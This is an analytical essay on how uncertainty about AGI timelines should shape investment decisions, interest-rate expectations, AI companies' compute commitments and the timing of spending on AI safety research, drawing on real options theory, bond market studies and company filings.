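Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory of when to invest in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can invest now or later holds what economists call a real option. It resembles a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so investing now makes sense only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the value of being able to wait. The argument applies when the company can't easily get its money back and expects to learn something by waiting.

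Suppose a project costs 100 and has an equal chance of being worth 180 or 40. Its average value is 110, so a company that invests now gains 10 on average. If the company can wait a year and find out which value is correct, it will invest only in the good case and gain 80. Its average gain from waiting is therefore 40, or about 36 after a year's discounting.

Waiting is better because it avoids an even chance of losing 60, which is worth 30, while delaying the good outcome costs only about 4. The bad outcome matters so much that a higher good payoff hardly changes the decision. If the good payoff were 700, investing now would gain 270 on average and waiting would gain 271.

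News about AI is rarely so conclusive. If the news pointed to the correct outcome only three times out of four, waiting would be worth about 20. That is much less than 36 but still twice the gain from investing now.

Being able to resell the project also weakens the case for waiting. If the company could sell it for the full 100 after a year, it would gain about 35 by investing now and have almost no reason to wait. Chips and data centres have second-hand buyers, but the owner would want to sell when AI had disappointed, and other owners would probably be selling at the same time.

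Competition is the strongest reason to move early. If rivals' moves cut the good payoff to 120 for a company that waits, waiting gains only 9, slightly less than investing at once. Investing in stages may do better than either. Suppose the company can protect the payoff of 180 by spending 20 now on a site and a power connection, and it spends the other 80 a year later only if the news is good. That plan gains about 25 on average, though without rivals it would be worse than waiting.

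Societies can face a similar choice. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a study by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of technologies that might cause a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a society can't reverse its decision to adopt such a technology, it should adopt it gradually and see what happens.

### Steady progress gives warning

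How much an investor can learn by waiting depends on how AI advances. If AI improves steadily, each year's results help show whether AGI is close. This favours spending in stages and committing more money as the evidence improves.

The constant yearly chance describes the opposite case, a breakthrough that comes without warning. After a year without AGI, the average remaining wait is still ten years and the payment on arrival is still worth 0.50, so the investor has learned nothing by waiting. In the example of the project that costs 100, a company that waited a year and learned nothing would only delay its average gain of 10, reducing its value today to 9.

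A sudden leap also benefits companies that are already prepared. Suppose AGI creates an income that lasts indefinitely, but a company needs three years to build the capacity to earn it. Starting after AGI arrives would cost that company 26% of the income's value, even if no rival took any of its customers. Buying chips in advance would be expensive, though. If the average wait were ten years and chips lasted five, a company that always kept a working set would buy about two and a half sets on average, including the one in use when AGI arrived. Securing land, power and skilled staff makes more sense, because most of what the company pays for remains useful.

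The same advance can look gradual to one investor and sudden to another. METR could see Anthropic's unreleased models improving during 2026, while the public saw only occasional releases. An outsider who plans to wait for clear evidence may therefore get it after better-informed rivals have bought the sites and signed the contracts.

### Why the prospect of AGI should raise interest rates

So far we have held the interest rate fixed, but expecting AGI could change it. Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have no use for savings. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up further, as Halperin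 explains in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, which rises with their chance of dying, and σ describes how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for "transformative AI" that goes well, which is far more growth than most definitions of AGI require.

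They tested the link between growth and real interest rates with economic forecasts and bond yields from many countries. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures.) When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The direction was consistent, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. At that half-point ratio, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 29, but nobody has data on growth anywhere near that fast.

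Studies of individuals offer some evidence about the effect of extinction risk. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it can't show how much a risk everyone shares would move interest rates.

Higher rates would also reduce the present value of AGI's own payoffs. If the rate in the first example rose from 10% to 15%, the value today of the payment on arrival would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 under the constant chance, and from 0.37 to 0.22 if AGI were certain to take ten years. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to AGI timelines partly because AGI might raise both companies' profits and the rate at which investors discount them. The profits could also go to an unlisted company,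 or a government could seize them, and shares would be worthless if everyone died.

Expecting AI to make people richer would not always raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, AI could create goods that people can't yet buy, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who expected a treatment that added decades of healthy life might save more to afford it, even if they also expected to be richer. Rates also might not rise if people cared only about how much they had compared with their neighbours, because growth that enriched everyone equally would leave them feeling no better off.

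People also have to expect the growth. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, makes a related point in Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He argues that a boom everyone expects is a reason for the central bank to consider higher rates, while a surprise boom leaves more room for lower ones.

### What bond markets have done

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly mistaken.

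Rates have risen since then. Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By November 23 it was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German stock portal aktiencheck.de. The portal's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds on November 19 at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

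Inflation was 3.8%, and investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. That is a more ordinary explanation for the rise in interest rates than AI, although many forecasts of AGI moved earlier in the same months. AI investment is also affecting rates now, whatever people believe about AGI. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that spending on data centres was pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing was offsetting this for the time being.

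Professional forecasters have become only slightly more optimistic about growth. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median forecast for yearly productivity growth over the next decade rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The long-run real rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. Both changes are in the direction Chow and colleagues would predict, but a median forecast of 1.8% doesn't suggest that many of these forecasters expect explosive growth.

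To isolate the effect of AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if investors thought each release brought rapid growth closer. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier. It was unlikely to be due to chance when measured over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but the evidence was weaker over 30 days.

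Under a simple version of the theory, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines would total about 1.5 points for growth and 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that faster AI progress than expected made investors so much more pessimistic about growth or so much less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations.

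The people who set bond prices may not share in the gains from AGI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes such a model, by the economist Caleb Maresca. In it, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If that is right, financing a risky project such as a data centre would be very expensive even with low bond yields.

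Another explanation is that rapid growth makes US government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, uses official estimates of how growth affects the budget. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in automatic spending. Faster growth therefore improves the government's finances, and an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of its debt by $1.3 trillion. Uncertainty helps bondholders here too, because an extra point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by only 87%.

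Andrews and Farboodi found little direct support for this explanation. The cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases. The gap between corporate and government yields also did not widen when AI news was good, as it might have if only government debt had become safer.

A third possibility comes from real options theory: if good news about AI makes companies postpone investments they can't reverse, they will borrow less for now, and interest rates could fall. Andrews and Farboodi mention this mechanism, which comes from a 2007 paper by Raj Chetty, but don't test it.

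The fall in yields may also depend on which models are in the sample. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of AGI's arrival moved similarly around both kinds of release, so the bond market was probably not responding only to the expected date of AGI. It might have been responding to who would profit from AI, or the release dates might have coincided with other news.

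*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI news, these estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle. AI could still have contributed through news that arrived on other days, but these results give no reason to treat the higher rates of 2026 as a sign that investors expect AGI.

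### What interest rates can rule out

Even if the theory is correct, a long-term interest rate says surprisingly little about the chance of AGI. Take the Ramsey rule with Chow and colleagues' numbers, so that the real rate is 2% now and will jump to 31% if growth reaches 30%. Consider a bond that makes one payment in thirty years, and suppose investors think explosive growth might begin in year 20:

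| Chance of explosive growth from year 20 | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The interest rate barely moves until investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, because the bond's price is an average over the possible futures. The bond is worth 0.55 without explosive growth and only 0.03 with it, so the price mostly reflects the future without it. The same averaging explains why an uncertain date raised the value of the first investment.

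On these assumptions, November's 30-year rate of 3.19% is compatible with a 32% chance of explosive growth from year 20. But if the rate would have been 3% without AI, it implies only a 6% chance. Nobody knows to within a percentage point what the rate would be without AI, especially since economists can't explain the last one-point rise.

Shorter-term bonds are more informative about the near future. If the normal rate is 2%, a ten-year real rate of 2.78% implies at most about a 10% chance that 30% growth will begin in year five. This supports Halperin's view that rates are good evidence against explosive growth soon. He adds that they would be much less useful for detecting growth of 5%, which would still be astonishing by historical standards.

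Many people who expect AGI don't expect 30% growth to follow, because building factories and changing how companies work takes time. If AGI raised growth to 5%, the real rate in this model would rise to 6%. Even if investors were certain that this would happen in twenty years, the 30-year rate would be only 3.3%, about a tenth of a percentage point above its November level.

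## What does the uncertainty mean for the money now going into AI?

Much of the money now going into AI could earn a return without AGI, as long as revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of its recent pace. The exceptions are mostly investments in companies that have promised to pay for far more computing power than their present customers need. Such a company could be right that AGI is coming and still go bankrupt because AGI arrived a year later than it expected. Research funders have a different problem, because some projects take a decade and extra money later can't make up for a late start.

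### How much companies are spending

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which uses company filings. Most of the money goes on data centres and chips for AI. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five companies' spending over the first nine months of 2026 at 2.3% of US GDP, a far larger share than broadband investment reached at its peak in 2000.

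The companies used to pay for this out of their profits, but in the latest quarter they spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its own spending. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026 the five companies' spending grew 70% a year and their operating cash flow grew 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends lasted another year, the quarterly shortfall would be nearly $150 billion. All five companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use.

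To fill the gap, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have borrowed $214 billion this year, up from $83 billion in 2025, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. AI companies have also raised more than $300 billion by selling shares. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, the five companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly outside that total. About $1 trillion of these commitments was for data centre leases that hadn't started yet.

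These promises can last much longer than the equipment. Cloud companies generally assume that a server lasts five or six years. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Meta will pay for some of its data-centre leases over as long as 30 years. A chip may still work after five years, but a newer one will do the same job more cheaply. Chips bought for $100 billion cost their owner $20 billion a year if they last five years, but about $33 billion a year if they last only three, in which case an owner who assumed five has been overstating its profits.

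AI models become outdated even faster. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### How much customers are paying

The research publication Exponential View estimates that AI revenue reached a yearly rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic's share was $81 billion, up from $9 billion at the start of the year.

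OpenAI has done worse. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue stayed at about $50 billion a year from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. Even so, the two companies' combined revenue is about $131 billion a year, well above the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026. Revenue can therefore exceed outside forecasts and still fall short of the level a company assumed when it planned its spending.

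Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Its revenue rose 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion, and the company went from a small operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) also gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, of which $94.3 billion is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the value of those notes changed as the company became more valuable.

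### Why companies buy before they know

A company that wants data centres ready when AGI arrives has to order them in advance, because they take a year or two to build. Moody's says manufacturers have already sold nearly all the memory they will make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

Buying too little computing power is also expensive. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold that year but was growing at a pace that would make it 80 times as big. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year* (2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power that it took all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. In a November survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits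 or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

But Anthropic's original plan turned out to be fairly good. By October its revenue was nine times its January level, close to the tenfold growth it had planned for the whole year. If in May it had bought enough compute for 80-fold growth, it would now be paying for far more than it could use.

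The shortage isn't universal either. The company with the most popular model can be short of compute while other owners have plenty to spare. In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of organisations running AI in production said the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time.

Companies also fear falling behind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, says the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. If that is right, a company that is late could lose its whole business. But every rival has the same fear, and if they all double their spending, the extra money puts none of them ahead.

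### Amodei on why he can't buy a trillion dollars of compute

Amodei expects AGI very soon, so his caution about buying compute is surprising. In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had a hunch that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive in 2026 or 2027, though he could be off by a year or two. Dwarkesh Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying trillions of dollars of compute.

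By Amodei's arithmetic, AGI arriving in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 would be enough to ruin Anthropic if it had ordered compute for the earlier date. The company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion, so two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that many customers, Anthropic would have to order the compute well in advance, and $1 trillion a year for five years is a $5 trillion commitment. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth instead of tenfold, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill.

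AGI would also take time to earn money. A drug discovered by AI would still need clinical trials, regulatory approval and factories to make it. Companies buying compute therefore have to guess both when AGI will arrive and when customers will start paying for what it does. Amodei is optimistic about both and finds it hard to imagine that the industry won't have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, but he still wouldn't risk Anthropic's survival on a particular year.

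He also used a simplified example to explain where profits come from. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars. The middle row below is his, and the others follow from the same assumptions:

| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | –$25 billion |
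| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

An AI company has to buy compute before it knows how much its customers will use, and its research gets what is left. If the company underestimates demand, it makes a lot of money but has little compute for its next model. If it overestimates demand, it has plenty of compute for research but loses money.

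Patel objected that geniuses would be useful even without customers, since they could do AI research or start their own companies, and that a rival might buy the trillion dollars' worth of compute. That is a good argument that the compute would be valuable, but lenders expect repayment on fixed dates, and research may not earn anything for years. Patel also suggested that Amodei was acting as if he thought AI was ten years from creating trillions of dollars of value, but caution can make sense even if he expected it sooner. If Amodei were 70% sure that revenue would reach $1 trillion on time and thought it would otherwise be $250 billion, ordering $1 trillion of compute a year would still mean a 30% chance of bankruptcy.

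Anthropic could probably survive a one-year error, even though its commitments of $895.4 billion at the end of September look like the bet he had ruled out. The payments stretch over many years, some as far as 2045, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Patience puts the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion, which is less than Anthropic's current yearly revenue. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised roughly $81 billion more when it went public in November.

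A longer disappointment would be harder to survive. Anthropic owes much of the money in its compute commitments however little compute it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

### Is AI paying its way?

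*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the AI100 panel's conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't show up in national statistics or in companies' returns. The Week cites a Bank of England estimate that companies adopting AI have become only 0.5% more productive over three years. VentureBeat found that just 10% of organisations had a figure, reviewed by their finance team, for the return on their AI infrastructure, though companies that haven't measured their return may still be earning one.

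Some of the benefit of AI also goes to people who pay little or nothing for it. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay. Companies don't receive that value as revenue, so they can't use it to repay their loans.

The panel is probably right about returns so far. But we would expect heavy spending and little return in the early years of any large construction project, whether or not it ends well. The source of the money is more informative, and it gives some reason to worry. More than half the money invested in AI companies from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies, according to Bank for International Settlements figures in The Week. For example, Nvidia invests in Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent compute from cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips. Many of Anthropic's customers are also start-ups that depend on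 investors. If investors lost confidence, these companies could lose funding and customers at the same time.

Some of the spending on AI depends on AGI being close, but Gary Marcus overstates how much. He told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI arriving soon, R&D World reports. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Amazon's cloud business grew 37% in its latest quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and its customers are paying for what computers can do now.

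Investors could also lose money even if Marcus is wrong about AGI, because competition might force AI companies to pass most of the benefits on to customers. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures that Yeni Şafak cites. At that price, customers have to use over 30 times as much to keep revenue level. So far their use has grown by more than that, but nobody knows how long this will continue.

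Lenders already charge more to finance computing power that has no committed customer. CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, pays 7% interest on most of its debt because its customers have excellent credit ratings. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that investors now want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, which fund the next wave of data centres. By early December, Nvidia's shares had fallen 38% from their peak, and Oracle's and CoreWeave's had each fallen 70%. Even so, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's example that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute. That is plausible for companies with fast-growing revenue, but much less so for those that already have to pay 15% to borrow.

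### Which investments need AGI, and by when?

Investors can find out how much an investment depends on AGI by calculating how fast revenue has to grow to make the investment profitable.

| Bet | What has to happen | Growth needed per year | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic covers its costs | Revenue grows 2% a month through 2030 | 1.3 times | 9 times from January to October 2026 |
| The industry's build-out from 2025 to 2032 pays off | AI revenue reaches $3.5 trillion by 2032 | 1.5 times | 4.2 times in the past year |
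| OpenAI meets its revenue forecast for 2027 | Revenue rises from $35 billion to $105 billion | 3 times | None from September to November |
| Anthropic buys $1 trillion of compute a year from late 2027 | Revenue rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion in two years | 10 times | 9 times from January to October 2026 |

The first row, Exponential View's estimate, doesn't require AGI. Growth of 2% a month would take Anthropic's revenue to about $218 billion a year by the end of 2030, which a very successful software company could conceivably earn. The main danger is that prices fall or a rival has a better model.

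The second row uses a Brookings Institution paper's projection that the industry will spend $10 trillion. According to The Week, AI companies are unlikely to earn the $3.5 trillion a year needed to justify that spending. Revenue would have to grow about 47% a year for six years. That is much slower than it has been growing, but the growth would have to last much longer. Patel puts the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year, so AI would have to earn the equivalent of about 7% of them. AI that does a good part of office work under human supervision might earn that much without meeting any of the stricter definitions of AGI.

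OpenAI's finances depend more on when AGI arrives. Freedom Bunker puts OpenAI's compute bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if it is spread evenly over the next four years. That annual bill is almost four times OpenAI's current revenue. OpenAI could pay it without AGI, but only if something makes customers spend several times as much within a few years. The last row shows the bet that Amodei turned down, and it is hard to see how that bet could pay off without AGI.

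### What the GATE model recommends

Spending on AI also affects when AGI arrives. GATE, a model of the economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, includes this effect. Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues describe the model in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation*.

In the model, investment pays for compute and for research into better chips and software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, and people can reinvest part of the extra output in compute. The model calculates the path of investment that makes people best off over time, giving more weight to benefits that come sooner. With its standard settings, the best plan is to start investing trillions of dollars a year immediately, many times what anyone was spending when the model came out.

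As a rough calculation, suppose that spending an extra $1 trillion could let AI do a tenth of the world's paid work one year sooner. With wages at $50 trillion a year, that would be worth about $5 trillion, so society would break even with only a 20% chance of success. At the same odds, a company that could keep just a tenth of the benefit would expect to get back $100 billion of the $1 trillion it spent.

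GATE's recommendation doesn't contradict Amodei. The standard version assumes that investors know how automation will respond to compute, so nobody borrows to build an AGI that turns out to need ten times as much compute as expected. It also calculates the best level of investment for society as a whole. Society still benefits when a company goes bankrupt, provided somebody else takes over its data centres. The model leaves out the possibility of an AI disaster, though it includes the extra cost of building very quickly, which keeps investment from rising even faster. Its results give good reason to think the potential benefits justify a lot of spending, but they are a poor guide to how much any particular company should borrow.

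If AGI's arrival date depends partly on spending, investors' doubts can delay it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts forecasting that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay near that level until 2030. If spending doesn't rise, Genewein and colleagues' estimate of yearly growth in effective compute falls from elevenfold to about 4.5-fold. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then take about 4.6 years instead of 2.9. AI companies could avoid some of this delay by using a larger share of the world's chips for training.

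### Should funders back alternatives to the leading method?

The five largest spenders together spend $2.5 billion a day, or about $100 million an hour. Yann LeCun's company AMI has raised about as much as they spend in ten hours. A charity or research council can't noticeably speed up the leading method, but it could double the money going into a neglected one.

Suppose that each doubling of a method's research money adds the same amount to its chance of success, if that method is the one AGI needs. The best split of the money then matches the probabilities, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI needs a method other than language models should want 10% of research money to go to alternatives. The assumption is crude, since money can't double the number of good ideas, but the example shows why a funder who is fairly confident in language models can still sensibly support something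 else.

Companies have little reason to pay for long-term research, because rivals can copy a published discovery and the benefits may take decades to arrive. Public and charitable funders can keep a field going until it becomes useful, as small groups did for neural networks, and so counter the loss of variety that Lu and colleagues worry about. Some methods show their advantage only at scale, so researchers may need access to compute more than salaries.

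A funder worried about the dangers of AGI might hesitate, because an alternative that works could bring AGI sooner. They could look for methods that are easier to check or control, or fund specialised AI. Marcus's favourite example of the latter is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts molecular structures. Biologists use it every day, and its value to them doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

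### Dividing safety research between this year and the next decade

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, discusses when to do such work. The main reason to wait is that people far from a danger can't see it clearly. Somebody who worked on AI safety in 1985 might have spent years on expert systems. But Ord identified several kinds of work that are better done early. A field's direction is easier to change before the field has settled on one. Researchers who improve their skills or recruit others early get the benefit for longer. Some projects also have many steps that must be done in order, so ten people can't finish ten years of work in one year. Ord advised doing more of this work while the danger is distant and moving to direct, targeted work as it gets closer.

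Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) adds a reason to concentrate on early dates. Only the people working now can help with AGI's dangers if it comes soon, because the many others who would have had time to work on them before a late arrival won't have started.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive before a ten-year project could finish. Quick projects matter only in that case, because if AGI comes later, somebody else will do them. Each doubling of the money for whichever kind of project turns out to matter adds the same benefit. If nobody else will fund the long projects, the best split is $40 million for quick projects and $60 million for long ones. If later funders will add $100 million to the long projects, the best split is $80 million for quick projects and $20 million for long ones.

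Ord's point about steps that follow one another is a reason to give longer projects more now, because money that arrives in 2033 can't fund work that has to start in 2027. If this makes the later $100 million only as useful as $50 million today, the best split is $60 million for quick projects and $40 million for longer ones. The chance of an early AGI matters even more. Under the same assumption about later funding, a funder who puts that chance at 20% should give quick projects $30 million, and one who puts it at 80% should give them everything. Both probabilities are within the range of the expert forecasts published in 2026.

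A funder also has to decide how quickly to spend. Money invested at 7% grows, but any left when AGI arrives may be useless for making it safe. Ignoring everything else, spending now is better if the chance of AGI in the next year is above about 6.5%. If the chance stays constant, that threshold corresponds to a median wait of about ten years. But spending everything at once would be wasteful, because the best projects run out and new researchers take time to train.

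In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a fuller model that includes these diminishing returns and lets research and influence lose value over time. They tentatively concluded that funders should be spending at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. The range is wide partly because the best rate depends on when AGI arrives. Most forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, which strengthens the case for spending quickly.

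AI that can do research makes it harder to judge which long projects to fund now. If it can do ten years of mathematical work in a few months, a funder gains little by starting that work today. AI can't so easily replace a decade spent training people or building an institution that governments trust, so these are better candidates for early funding than a long proof that AI might soon finish.

### Which decisions depend on the date?

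An investment decision depends on when AGI arrives if the right choice for AGI in 2028 would be the wrong one for AGI in 2050.

| Decision | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips for customers who don't exist yet | Could be very profitable | The chips wear out about 20 years too early |
| Sign a ten-year compute contract with no way out | Secures scarce capacity | Ordinary customers have to cover the cost |
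| Buy land and a grid connection in stages | Useful if the connection is ready in time | Useful for ordinary computing |
| Start a ten-year safety project | Unfinished | Finished with time to spare |
| Find and fix dangerous behaviour in current models | Directly useful | Protects people in the meantime |
| Train safety researchers | Some are ready in time | They have long careers ahead of them |

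The first two decisions depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so a company making them should know how long a delay it could survive before running out of money. The ten-year safety project also depends on the date, but the funder can lose only the grant, so it makes sense to fund some of these projects even with a short timeline. The other three decisions are worthwhile whether AGI comes early or late. A company can also make a date-dependent decision safer by paying for the right to cancel. For example, an investor who sees a 30% chance that AGI will be late, and would then lose $600 million on a $1 billion chip order, should be willing to pay up to $180 million for the right to cancel in time.
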